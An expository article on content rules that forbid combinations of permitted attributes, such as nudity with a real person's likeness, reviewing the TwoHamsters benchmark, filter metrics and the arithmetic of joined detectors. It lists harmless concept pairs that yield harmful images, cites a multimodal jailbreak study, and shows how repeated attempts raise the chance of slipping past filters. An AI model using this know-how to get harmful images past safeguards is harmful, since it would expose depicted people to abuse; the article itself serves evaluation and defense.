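# Content policies that forbid combinations of individually permitted requests

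## What is a rule against a combination?

Nonconsensual intimate imagery consists of nude or sexual images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Many online services forbid it, including some that generally allow both nudity and pictures of real people. Under X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026), for example, a user may post consensual adult nudity if it carries an adult-content label, and may post photographs of real people taken in public. But the user may not post a picture that sexualizes an identifiable real adult without that adult's explicit consent, or ask an AI tool to make one, even if the attempt fails.

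A combination rule forbids two or more attributes together but permits each of them alone. An attribute is a property of a request or an output that a rule refers to, such as nudity or a real person's likeness. The usual alternative is a blanket ban, which forbids one attribute in every context and therefore every combination containing it. A service that forbids nudity only in combination with a real person's likeness has to check who is in every nude picture, which is unnecessary if it bans all nudity.

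Combination rules are older than generative models, the programs that produce pictures or text on request. A platform that hosts other people's pictures can wait for a complaint before applying such a rule, but the provider of an image generator has to decide whether to allow a picture before it exists.

Leaving consent aside, the rule forbids only one of the four combinations of nudity and real identity, a nude picture of a real person. A filter that detects only nudity must treat nude pictures of real and invented people alike, so it either blocks permitted pictures or lets violations through. A more accurate nudity detector does not fix this.

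### The formal statement

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, put the problem into symbols for text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture. They built a test set called TwoHamsters, with about 20,000 prompts and 51 pairs of harmless concepts that turn harmful together. (Hamsters are solitary, and two in one cage will fight.) In their definition, a compositional failure, meaning a harmful output made from parts that each pass the rules alone, occurs when

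(∀ vᵢ ∈ V, F(vᵢ) = 1) ∧ F(G(V)) = 0

V is a set of visual concepts, for instance a child and a wine bottle, and vᵢ is any one member of that set. The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and". F is a safety judgment with two values, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. G is the generation system, which takes a request and returns an image, so G(V) is the picture that results when the system puts all the concepts into one scene. In words: every concept is safe by itself, and the picture that combines them is unsafe. For a pair the statement becomes

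F(v₁) = 1 ∧ F(v₂) = 1 ∧ F(G(v₁ ⊕ v₂)) = 0

where ⊕ stands for the blending that the model performs. Zhang and colleagues mostly test pairs, because people can check pairs reliably, but the definition allows any number of parts, and they give examples in which three or four ordinary things suggest harm only when all of them are present.

They count a picture as a failure only if it is unsafe and shows every concept in V. Without this condition, a weak model would appear safe when it had only failed to draw the wine bottle. The condition also excludes pictures that are unsafe for an unrelated reason.

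Zhang and colleagues define F as a judgment that agrees with platform policies and with human opinion. This is an idealization, because providers' real filters only approximate F and make errors.

A combination can include images as well as words. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) applied a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. Each test item pairs a picture with a text that, like the picture, carries no significant harm alone, but the answer to both together may be unsafe. Similarly, requests for intimate imagery often combine an ordinary photograph of a clothed person with a short instruction to edit it.

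### Three kinds of combination

Combination rules differ in where the evidence lies, and this decides what a safeguard needs to know.

A rule against pictures of underage drinking combines two visible attributes, a child and alcohol, so in principle an observer can apply it from the picture alone. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "kids", "drink" and "wine", which are each harmless but together depict underage drinking. The word "drink" matters because a picture of a child at a family dinner with a bottle of wine on the table breaks no ordinary rule. A filter therefore has to detect how the things in the picture relate to one another, which a list of objects would not show. The paper points out two further difficulties. Different combinations can express the same theme (boys and beer as well as kids and wine),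 and nobody has a settled list of risky combinations like those for single concepts such as nudity and violence.

Nudity combined with a real identity is harder to detect, because the picture shows the nudity but not whether the person exists. A photorealistic nude of an invented woman may look as real as one of a living woman. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) lists detecting a real, identifiable person as an open problem (NCII is nonconsensual intimate imagery, and CSAM is child sexual abuse material). It considers an investigation into someone who possesses an AI-generated intimate image in a jurisdiction where possessing NCII is illegal. If the subject is fictional, the image is not NCII. People disagree about how closely an image has to resemble somebody, automated tools may not recognize people the way humans do, and the face may be hidden. A safeguard for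 this kind of rule needs something to compare the picture with, such as a name in the request or a photograph the user uploaded.

Consent raises a different problem, because a filter could identify everyone in a picture and still be unable to determine whether the rule applies. Suppose a woman posts a nude photograph of herself, and a former partner later posts the same file without her consent. The first post is permitted and the second is a violation, but the images are identical, so no function of the image alone can separate them. In the notation above, F would need a second input recording what the person shown has agreed to.

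Records of consent rarely exist. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) contrasts sexual images of adults with those of children. Any sexually explicit depiction of a minor is illegal in the United States regardless of consent, so detection tools can use databases of known illegal images. A similar database for adults is harder to build because a collection of nude images does not show who consented.

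A consent rule also has to settle what happens when nobody knows whether the person consented. X asks for clear signs of explicit consent, such as the person shown having posted the picture or replied to it with approval. According to *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a June 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, Meta removes nonconsensual intimate imagery only when three conditions are all met: the image is non-commercial and comes from a private setting; the person is nude, nearly nude or in a sexual situation; and some signal indicates that consent is missing. A vengeful caption or a report from the person shown counts as such a signal. A lack of evidence about consent therefore counts against the picture under X's written rule but in its favor under Meta's. X is less strict in practice, though. If a picture is not explicit and X is unsure about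 consent, it limits the picture's visibility until it hears from the person or a representative.

The Board asked Meta to treat AI-generated sexualized impersonation of a real person as a signal, by itself, of missing consent. Meta replied in its page on the case, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), that the proposal was not operationally feasible and that people sometimes share such images of themselves approvingly. The second point is surely true of some images, but it is a weaker answer when the person depicted does not know the image exists and so cannot send the report that Meta is waiting for.

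### One request through a service

Suppose a service permits adult nudity but forbids nonconsensual intimate imagery. A user uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and asks for a nude version. A typical service could stop this request at several points.

The first check is the prompt filter, which examines the user's request before the service generates anything. A filter that uses a list of forbidden words lets a request for nudity through because this service permits nudity. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the characteristic blind spot of text filters, which judge each concept in isolation. Newer filters examine more of the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes checks by a language model before a request reaches the image generator, and a joint analysis of the uploaded picture and the written instruction. Such an analysis can detect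 that someone wants to undress the person in a photograph, but it cannot determine whether that person is the user, a consenting partner, a stranger, or a face created by another image generator.

The next check is the model's own refusal, which comes from training rather than a separate program. The model receives the same request, with no additional facts about identity or consent. Training it to refuse also conflicts with rewarding it for drawing what the user asked for, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this reward often overrides whatever sensitivity to risky combinations the model has. In their tests, image models that managed to draw both parts of a pair seldom avoided the harmful result.

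If nothing has stopped the request, the model generates the picture. Only now do nudity and this woman's likeness exist together in one image.

An output filter then checks the picture before the user sees it. Unlike every earlier stage, it examines what the model drew, including any nudity that the request never mentioned. If the filter receives only the image, it can detect a nude adult but has no grounds to block the picture. If the service also passes along the uploaded photograph, the filter can compare the two faces and conclude that the picture shows the same woman, but it still has no information about her name or wishes.

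OpenAI has published rates for its own layers, from a set of prompts that it designed to produce violations. One of its two new models produced a safe picture for 10.4% of the sexual prompts, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and an unsafe picture would have reached the user in 0.52% of cases. These figures indicate that, at least for sexual content, safety depends much more on blocking than on the model's own tendency to produce safe pictures. They do not give a separate rate for the combination, because OpenAI counts compromising depictions of real people under "other", a row that also includes religious satire and attempts to break the safeguards. In that row, an unsafe picture would have reached the user in 1.64% of cases.

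The last stage is review after a report, the only stage at which the woman in the picture can be heard. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets out a typical procedure for the company's chatbot, Grok. The person shown, or someone with authority to represent them, explains why the image is nonconsensual, and xAI commits to removing a violating image within 48 hours of a valid request. The reporter does not need an account. The report supplies the missing facts about identity and consent, but late, and only for pictures that somebody finds.

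The case before the Oversight Board shows how the stage can fail even after somebody has found the picture. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman whose underwear was visible in a few frames. Meta's automated system flagged it the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but did not prioritize it for human review. Two users reported it. One of them, who later appealed to the Board, said that the video impersonated a friend without her consent and that the friend had already closed her account. Meta left the video up but restricted it to adults. It told the Board it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", since she had not reported the video, and that a report from her would have made it a violation. Meta does not generally rely on reports from friends because it cannot verify at scale who has permission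 to speak for someone else, and a false claim could take down a picture that its subject was happy to share. The Board overturned the decision nine months after the video appeared.

### Recall, false alarm rate and precision

Three rates describe how well a filter works, and a small example can define them. Suppose a filter receives twenty requests. Five are violations because they ask for nude pictures of real people who have not consented. The other fifteen are permitted. Eight of these ask for nude pictures of invented adults, and seven ask for ordinary clothed pictures of real people. The filter blocks six requests, as follows.

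| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 violations | 4 | 1 |
| 15 permitted requests | 2 | 13 |

Recall is the share of violations that the filter catches, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of permitted items that it blocks, 2 out of 15, or about 13%. Precision is the share of blocked items that are violations, 4 out of 6, or about 67%. Google defines these measures the same way in its machine-learning course, but calls the false alarm rate the "false positive rate".

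A blanket ban on nudity, applied without error to the same twenty requests, would block thirteen of them. Measured against the original rule, recall would rise to 100%, but the false alarm rate would rise to 8 out of 15 (53%) and precision would fall to 5 out of 13 (38%).

Unlike recall and the false alarm rate, precision also depends on how common violations are. If 1,500 permitted requests arrived instead of fifteen, with the same five violations and the first filter's error rates, the filter would still catch four violations but would also block 200 permitted requests, so its precision would drop to about 2%. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues tested filters on roughly ten unsafe pictures for every safe one, and they warn that this inflates precision. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide, because a filter that blocked nothing would decide 1,500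 of those 1,505 requests correctly.

Most filters produce a score and block when it exceeds a threshold the provider chooses. Lowering the threshold tends to reduce missed violations but increase false alarms. A provider can therefore achieve almost any recall, the share of violations caught, by accepting enough false alarms. Without the false alarm rate, recall is little evidence of whether a filter can distinguish the forbidden combination from its permitted parts.

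## How often do image models make harmful pictures from harmless parts?

Zhang and colleagues ran the TwoHamsters prompts through text-to-image models and counted the harmful pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that anyone can download and modify, avoided a harmful picture for 58.54% of the prompts that combined two harmless parts. FLUX.1, a far more capable downloadable model from 2024, did so for 1.57%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models become less safe as they get better at following instructions, but most of the gap comes from the older model failing to draw what the prompts described.

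### Choosing the pairs

Zhang and colleagues started from the usage policies of commercial image services and asked language models to propose pairs of concepts. Offense varies with place and religion, so they had the language models answer as people from different regions, cultures and faiths. A committee then picked the 51 pairs that fit the definition, which fall into six categories.

| Category | Pairs | Examples |
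|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | Muslim and pork; Asian person and mathematical formula |
| Violence and physical harm | 12 | mask and bank; knife and cat |
| Regulated goods and restricted activities | 9 | child and wine bottle; playing card and chip |
| Societal harm and public crisis | 8 | flame and school; garbage and city |
| Sexual exploitation and adult content | 5 | banana and milk; bathing and camera |
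| Harassment and defamation | 3 | student and worn-out backpack; Elon Musk and trash can |

Some prompts came from existing datasets. A language model wrote others in sets of three: one prompt that combined the two concepts, and one for each concept alone, with no hint of the other. A list of forbidden words kept out explicit requests for violence or crime, so that any harm had to come from the combination.

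This produced more than 100,000 candidates, which Zhang and colleagues cut to about 20,000. They removed near-duplicates, generated pictures for each set of three, and kept a set only if the combined picture showed both concepts about as clearly as the single-concept pictures did. Two reviewers then independently checked each sample and removed about 5% as borderline. The authors did all the labeling themselves. Their agreement was 0.73 on Gwet's AC1, a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable for judgments about offense, but people applying the same definition still disagreed on a fair number of pictures.

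The screening pictures came from FLUX.1, which is also one of the audited models. A prompt entered the test set only if FLUX.1 had already drawn both of its concepts, so FLUX.1 was almost certain to score badly. Its score of 1.57% is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle an ordinary user's requests. *InGuard* (2026) makes the same objection to Six-CD, an earlier test set that keeps only prompts known to yield unsafe images, which raises the failure rate "by construction".

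### Why a failed drawing looks safe

TwoHamsters has two measures of safety. Let N be the number of prompts that combine a pair, B the number of resulting pictures in which both concepts appear, and H the number that show both concepts and are harmful. Then

defense rate = 1 − H/N

conditional defense rate = 1 − H/B

The defense rate counts every harmful picture that the model avoided, for whatever reason. The conditional defense rate considers only the pictures in which both concepts appeared. Since H/N equals B/N times H/B, the two are linked:

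defense rate = 1 − (B/N) × (1 − conditional defense rate)

Suppose two models each receive 100 prompts that combine a child with a wine bottle. The weak model often leaves out the bottle or draws an unrecognizable child, so only 40 of its pictures show both concepts. Of those, 36 are harmful, so its defense rate across all 100 prompts is 64%. The strong model draws both concepts every time, and 90 of its pictures are harmful, so its defense rate is 10%. The conditional defense rate, which counts only pictures that show both concepts, is 10% for both models (4 of 40 and 10 of 100). The weak model's defense rate is higher only because it often fails to draw what the user asked for.

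The real results are similar. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a conditional defense rate of 14.67%, against 0.93% for FLUX.1. Using these figures, the equation implies that both concepts appeared in about 49% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and more than 99% of FLUX.1's. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 had drawn both concepts as often as FLUX.1, and had remained just as likely to produce harm when it did, its defense rate would have been about 15% instead of 58.54%. Failure to draw both concepts therefore accounts for roughly 43 of the 57 percentage points between the two models' defense rates.

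Some of the remaining 14 points may also reflect drawing skill. A weak model can draw both things but miss the relation between them that makes the picture harmful. For instance, one pair is a car and a dog in front of it, and a picture with the dog beside the car would be harmless.

### Does following instructions make a model less safe?

Zhang and colleagues call their finding an "Instruction-Safety" dilemma. The first version of their paper, from April 2026, used about 17,500 prompts and allows a comparison of ten models. Its only defense measure is the unconditional defense rate, but it also reports the share of single-concept prompts that each model drew correctly.

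| Model | Defense rate | Single concepts drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41.00% | 89.55% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.91% | 89.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 29.54% | 93.36% |
| Janus-Pro | 19.01% | 90.90% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 16.64% | 95.86% |
| PixArt-α | 11.34% | 98.14% |
| Playground 2.5 | 10.29% | 97.10% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.45% | 98.05% |
| CogView4 | 3.28% | 98.38% |
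| FLUX.1 | 0.48% | 99.56% |

The two columns are in almost exactly opposite order, with a rank correlation of about −0.94. But a strong correlation would appear even if harmfulness had no effect on what any of the ten models drew, because the defense rate counts a failed drawing as a successful defense.

The relation is also much weaker when the measure of instruction following comes from another source. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Janus-Pro*, report that the larger version of Janus-Pro, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, scores 80% on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects, counts, colors and positions appear in the picture. Stable Diffusion XL scores 55%. Janus-Pro nevertheless has the higher defense rate of the two, the opposite of what we would expect if following instructions made models less safe. The smaller version of Janus-Pro scores 73%, so the mismatch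 does not depend on which size Zhang and colleagues tested. PixArt-α does not fit either, since its defense rate is less than half that of Stable Diffusion 2.1 even though it scores slightly lower on GenEval (48% against 50%).

Janus-Pro fits the trend only if its capability is measured with Zhang and colleagues' own test. In their revised paper, it scores just 17.80% for following safe prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues report 89% on GenEval prompts that ask for two objects. Low resolution is unlikely to explain the gap. Janus-Pro's pictures are only 384 pixels on a side, but the automated judge also works at that size, according to the April version of the paper.

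Alibaba's Qwen-Image raises a similar doubt. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) claims the highest overall score on DPG, a benchmark of long, detailed prompts. Qwen-Image's defense rate in TwoHamsters is 23.45%, about fifteen times that of FLUX.1, although Zhang and colleagues may have tested a later version.

Other audits also count a model's inability as safety. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with TwoHamsters, tested openly unsafe prompts on two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and on five models that combine image generation with a language model. On one set of long prompts, 61.3% of Janus-Pro's pictures were unsafe, against 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. TwoHamsters rated Janus-Pro the safer of the two.

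Damaged pictures, such as meaningless patches or garbled lettering, explained the difference in unsafe rates. For 50 prompts taken from an online forum, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures 80.0% of the time and Janus-Pro never did. The safety classifier passed 99.4% of the damaged pictures as safe. When Leng and colleagues replaced the offensive words with innocent ones, 75.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures were still damaged, so the damage came from poor comprehension of the language rather than suppression of offensive content. They attribute the higher unsafe rates of models like Janus-Pro to better comprehension rather than weaker safety training.

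Earlier work on harm from combining pictures with written words found similar results. In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,400 prompts for a scene containing a sign, where neither the scene nor the words on the sign would be harmful alone. The share of harmful pictures ranged from 7.4% to 69.1% across nine models. For OpenAI's DALL·E 3, it was 68.2% of the pictures that passed the company's own filter. Ranking the models by how well they spelled fragments of the text gives nearly the same order as ranking them by harm. Safe Latent Diffusion, which was designed for safety, had the lowest rate, but Liu and colleagues think this is mainly because it spelled only 3.3% of the fragments correctly.

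However, stronger models are not riskier on every subject. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on openly risky prompts and, like TwoHamsters, found that stronger models tended to be riskier. The differences were modest, with 79.0% of prompts producing a risky picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 88.9% from FLUX. The test also used only prompts that had already worked on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, two of the eight models. The order was different for explicit pornography, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced for 97.6% of the prompts and PixArt-α, a newer model, for 20.8%. PixArt-α readily drew most of the other risky subjects, so its low rate for pornography was not due to a lack of skill.

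In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model repeatedly on collections of pictures with different shares of unsafe images. The share of unsafe test pictures rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe. Standard scores for image quality and for the match between picture and prompt did not measurably change, so two models can follow instructions equally well and still differ in safety. Across 17 open models, the unsafe share rose by about 6 percentage points a year, and the experiment indicates that developers' choices contribute to this rise.

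That experiment mostly concerned explicit content, but its remaining 16.6% is more relevant to combinations. A model that had seen no picture labeled unsafe could still produce an unsafe one. Friedrich and colleagues suspect this is partly because the model can combine familiar things in new ways, an ability that also makes image generators useful.

On balance, the evidence suggests that greater ability reveals a weakness that earlier models already had. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 successfully drew both concepts, it produced a harmful picture 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also mapped which regions of a FLUX.1 picture correspond to which words. Words for ordinary things, such as cotton and beer, matched the right regions, but words for the harmful meaning did not. A few such maps are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that FLUX.1 draws the parts without representing what they mean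 together. Whether greater ability creates the weakness or reveals it makes little difference to users, since a more capable model without safeguards still produces more harmful pictures. It matters to developers because it means they do not have to make a model worse at following instructions to make it safer.

### What the judge counts as harm

Zhang and colleagues trained their own automated judge to score the pictures. It adds three small classifiers to an existing image-recognition model. Two identify the concepts in the picture with more than 98% accuracy, and the third identifies the category of harm with only about 80%. Because of this gap, when the April version detected both concepts in a listed pair with high confidence, it used that pair's harm category as its verdict, regardless of the third classifier's output.

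This comes close to assuming the answer, since even the family dinner with a child and a bottle of wine would count as harmful. No model can do well on the conditional defense rate if drawing both concepts is already a violation. The revised paper describes a judge that combines the outputs of all three classifiers, which should help, but FLUX.1's rate of 0.93% may still be so low partly because of the judge.

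The judge's scores agree well with human ratings on the pairs it was trained for, with a correlation of 0.83 over 500 pictures. The correlation falls to 0.49 on 500 pictures of unfamiliar combinations from the test set of Nie and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge can replace human raters, which is plausible for their own 51 pairs, but on the unfamiliar combinations its scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings.

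Some of the combinations are not even clearly harmful. The hate category includes a Muslim with an airplane and an Asian person with a mathematical formula. A model with a perfect defense rate would never show a Muslim passenger on a flight or an Asian mathematician at a blackboard, and many people would find that more discriminatory than the pictures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these harms depend on culture and change over time. For such pairs, the caption or purpose often determines whether a picture is offensive, and a judge given only the image cannot take either into account.

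Results also varied widely among the 51 pairs, which the averages don't show. Models almost never avoided the harmful picture for Notre-Dame and flames, but avoided it comparatively often for a school and flames. Perhaps the burning cathedral was easy to draw because there are many photographs of its 2019 fire.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The revised version gives a total of 20,073 prompts, but the parts it lists add up to 19,573. The April version gives an average defense rate of 11.09% for its hate category, but the ten models' figures average about 14.5%. Stable Diffusion 1.4's defense rate rose from 40.91% in the April version to 58.54% in the revised one, although the model had not changed. These discrepancies do not affect the large gap between the oldest and newest models, but they make small differences between models hard to trust.

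### Sexual pairs and real people

Only five of the 51 pairs are sexual. Three are innuendo with food or household objects. One pairs a child with a priest, which alludes to clerical abuse. The last pairs bathing with a camera, which suggests secret filming and is the closest to nonconsensual intimate imagery. None of the pairs includes nudity as a concept.

In the April version, models avoided the harmful picture for 21.85% of the sexual prompts on average, compared with 8.81% for harassment. Zhang and colleagues infer that developers have concentrated on nudity and neglected subtler harms, but this is doubtful. Models avoided the harmful picture slightly more often, 23.64% on average, for pairs that mock religions and cultures. Much of the sexual average also comes from the early Stable Diffusion models, which failed to draw many things.

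Two pairs involve real people, Donald Trump with a dress and Elon Musk with a trash can. Neither is sexual, so TwoHamsters doesn't test nudity combined with a real person's identity, and none of its rates can substitute for such a test. The average defense rate for the Musk pair was close to zero, so the models could evidently produce a recognizable likeness of a famous man and place it in a demeaning scene. Most victims of intimate deepfakes, however, are not famous enough for a model to generate their likeness from a name.

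## What happens when separate detectors are joined with "and"?

An image generator that can draw both parts of a harmful combination rarely avoids combining them by itself, so a service with a combination rule needs a filter. The simplest filter joins two detectors. Detector A detects nudity, detector B detects a real person, and the service blocks a picture only when both fire. B might compare faces with a photograph the user uploaded, but only its error rates matter for the arithmetic.

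Companies already build filters this way. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) describes moderation services that sell scores for separate questions, such as whether an image contains a child, a weapon or violence. Each customer writes its own policy as a logical formula over those scores. A platform for children might block a picture if it contains a child AND (a weapon OR violence). When the policy changes, the customer edits the formula without relabeling images or retraining a model.

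*Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) describes a planned system with the same structure for finding child sexual abuse material. One model estimates age and another recognizes sexually explicit content. Gutfeter and colleagues considered separate modules more flexible than a single network, whose decisions are also hard to interpret. Being able to interpret decisions matters here because the law does not let the developers look at most of the images.

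### Recall and false alarms under the joint rule

Write r for a detector's recall and f for its false alarm rate. A violation has both attributes, so the filter catches it only if both detectors fire. The probability of this is A's recall multiplied by B's recall on the violations that A has flagged. If the two detectors' errors are independent, B does equally well on those violations as on any others, and

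joint recall = r_A × r_B

A rule that requires both detectors to fire catches no more than the weaker one would catch alone, and usually less. Each added condition lowers recall further. Four independent detectors that each catch 90% of what they look for would together catch about 66% of the forbidden combinations.

The false alarm rate depends on which attribute a permitted picture has.

| Permitted picture | What leads to a wrongful block | Probability |
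|---|---|---|
| Nude, invented adult | A is right and B is wrong | r_A × f_B |
| Clothed, real person | A is wrong and B is right | f_A × r_B |
| Clothed, invented person | Both are wrong | f_A × f_B |

Only the bottom row resembles the medical practice of joining two tests for the same disease with "and", where a healthy patient gets a false diagnosis only if both tests are wrong. If each test has a false alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, that happens 0.25% of the time. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, therefore recommend the "and" rule for rare diseases. But a nude picture of an invented adult already has one of the two attributes. A fires correctly, so one error by B is enough to block the picture, which means the joint rule gives the least protection to the permitted pictures that most resemble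 violations.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose users generate 100,000 permitted nude pictures of fictional adults and 1,000 forbidden nude pictures of real people. A recognizes nudity in 95% of nude pictures. B has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Their errors are independent, and each picture shows one person.

The joint rule catches 0.95 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 760 violations and wrongly blocks 0.95 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 4,750 permitted pictures. Banning all nudity with detector A alone gives very different results.

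| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted pictures blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rule | 760 | 240 | 4,750 | 14% |
| Ban on nudity | 950 | 50 | 95,000 | 1% |

(Precision in both rows is measured against the combination rule.)

Only 760 of the 5,510 pictures that the joint rule blocks, or about 14%, are violations, although neither detector is especially bad. This is again because violations are rare. The rule blocks 76% of violations and 4.75% of permitted nude pictures, so it is 16 times as likely to block a violation as a permitted picture. But there are 100 permitted pictures for every violation, so the rule blocks 100 permitted pictures for every 16 violations it blocks, and 16 out of 116 is about 14%.

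The factor of 16 is B's recall divided by its false alarm rate, 0.80/0.05. A's recall cancels out because A fires equally often on permitted and forbidden nudes. A better nudity detector would catch more violations but leave precision at 14%. For half of the blocked pictures to be violations, B's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8% with no loss of recall.

Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects intruders on computer networks, and estimated that its false alarm rate might have to be as low as 1 in 100,000.

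The example leaves out false alarms on clothed pictures. A service that produces far more clothed pictures than nude ones could wrongly block many clothed ones too, so the real precision would be lower than 14%.

A service can save computation by running the detectors in sequence and skipping the second check when the first finds nothing. The order affects how much computation is needed but not the verdicts. In the example, running A first would leave 95,950 pictures for B to check, whereas running B first would leave only 5,800 for A. If clothed pictures were included, starting with A might take less computation, especially if identifying people takes more than recognizing nudity.

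### What a lower threshold costs

B misses most of the 240 violations that get through, so a provider might lower the threshold at which B fires. Suppose this raises B's recall from 80% to 90% and its false alarm rate from 5% to 15%. The joint rule would then catch 855 violations and wrongly block 14,250 permitted pictures, and its precision would fall to about 6%. The provider would catch 95 more violations but block 9,500 more permitted pictures, or 100 for each additional violation caught.

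Real detectors can show a similar trade-off. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways of finding children in collections of captioned images. On one collection, the best detector that used only the image had a recall of 87.9% and a false alarm rate of 10.9%. The method with the highest recall also used captions and flagged an image if either of two checks was positive. It had a recall of 93.9% but a false alarm rate of 35.0%.

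If the provider keeps lowering B's threshold, B eventually fires on every picture, and the joint rule becomes the ban on nudity. Compared with the original joint rule, the ban catches 190 more violations and blocks 90,250 more permitted pictures, or 475 permitted pictures for each additional violation caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a provider weighs missed violations against blocked permitted pictures.

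In this example, lowering A's threshold gives a better trade-off. Raising A's recall from 95% to 99% would catch 32 more violations and block only 200 more permitted nudes. But the example does not count clothed pictures that A mistakes for nudes, such as people on a beach, and these would make up most of the added mistakes.

Thresholds therefore have to be chosen together. Son and colleagues point out that a score of 0.42 may be strong evidence from one detector and weak evidence from another, because raw scores are not reliable probabilities. They developed a method that adjusts all the thresholds together to maximize recall at a required precision, and tested it on Korean comments scored by nine hate-speech detectors, with a required precision of 90%. When any one detector was enough to flag a comment, the tuned thresholds caught 94% of the hateful comments. The reverse task joined the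 detectors with "and", clearing a comment automatically only if all nine found nothing. The best tuned thresholds cleared only 31% of the harmless comments, and a uniform threshold of 0.5 could not reach the required precision. Son and colleagues suspect that "and" is harder because fewer items satisfy every condition.

A model trained for the second task did slightly worse, clearing 28%. This result is encouraging for joined detectors, but Son and colleagues appear to have tuned and scored the thresholds on the same comments, which would inflate their results. On moderation data from a social app, tuning improved recall by 6.5% over thresholds the company's experts had set by hand.

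Even well-chosen separate thresholds discard information. With both set at 0.5, the joint rule blocks a picture that scores 0.51 on each detector. It passes one that scores 0.49 for nudity and 0.99 for a real person, although the second picture may well be the likelier violation. The alternative is to compute one score from both and set a single threshold on it. In theory the best such score is the likelihood ratio,

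L(a, b) = P(a, b | violation) / P(a, b | permitted)

where a and b are the two detectors' scores. It measures how much more common that pair of scores is among violations than among permitted pictures. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, by which no other way of combining two scores gives higher recall at the same false alarm rate. In practice, a simple regression on labeled examples can estimate an equivalent score.

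In the worked example, though, a joint score would hardly help. Every picture there is nude, so A's score doesn't help determine whether the person is real, and it cancels out of the ratio. A joint score helps in mixed traffic, with pictures that are only arguably nude. Estimating the ratio also requires labeled examples of the combination itself, and a provider can't freely collect nonconsensual intimate images, although it can train separate detectors on ordinary nudes and ordinary portraits.

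### When the errors are related

Multiplying the recalls of A and B assumes that their misses are independent. Often they aren't, since a dark or blurred picture may cause both detectors to miss a violation. Such shared misses raise the joint recall above the product, because two errors on the same picture lose only one violation instead of two.

In the example, A misses 50 violations and B misses 200. If all of A's misses are also among B's, the joint rule misses 200 and catches 800. If the two sets do not overlap at all, it misses 250 and catches 750. So the joint recall must lie between 75% and 80%, whatever the relation between the errors. Böttcher and colleagues give the general limits, known as the Boole–Fréchet inequalities:

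max(0, r_A + r_B − 1) ≤ joint recall ≤ min(r_A, r_B)

The range is narrow here only because A's recall is so high. Two detectors with 70% recall each could have a joint recall anywhere from 40% to 70%.

The unfavorable end is plausible for intimate images, because each detector may fail on images where the other succeeds. In a close-up of a body, the nudity is obvious but the face may be outside the frame. In a picture that is mostly face, B has plenty of information, but the only sign of nudity for A may be bare shoulders.

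Böttcher and colleagues also examined 36 pairs of rapid antibody tests for COVID-19 and found that both tests detected an infection 1.42 times as often, on average, as they would if they were independent. In the worked example, this factor cannot exceed about 1.05, because the joint recall is at most 80%. With weaker detectors the factor can be larger, so multiplying their published recalls may underestimate the joint recall.

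Shared errors make the joint rule block more permitted pictures. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) note in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that under an "and" rule, positively correlated results among healthy people produce more false diagnoses. In the example, this could add only a few wrongly blocked pictures. B wrongly fires on 5,000 permitted nudes, so the joint rule can block at most 5,000, and it would already block 4,750 if the detectors were independent.

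A provider that has tested A on one set of pictures and B on another cannot tell where its filter falls within these ranges. It has to run both detectors on the same violations and count how often both fail on the same one.

### Repeated attempts

A user whose request fails can try again. Creţu and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in n independent tries as 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the chance of success on a single try. For a filter, success means a miss, so s is 1 minus the recall, and the formula becomes

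chance of at least one miss = 1 − recallⁿ

Under the joint rule, with a recall of 76%, the chance that at least one forbidden picture gets through passes 50% on the third try and 95% on the eleventh. Under the ban, with a recall of 95%, it passes 50% on the fourteenth try and 95% on the fifty-ninth. These figures assume that the model would draw the forbidden picture every time without a filter.

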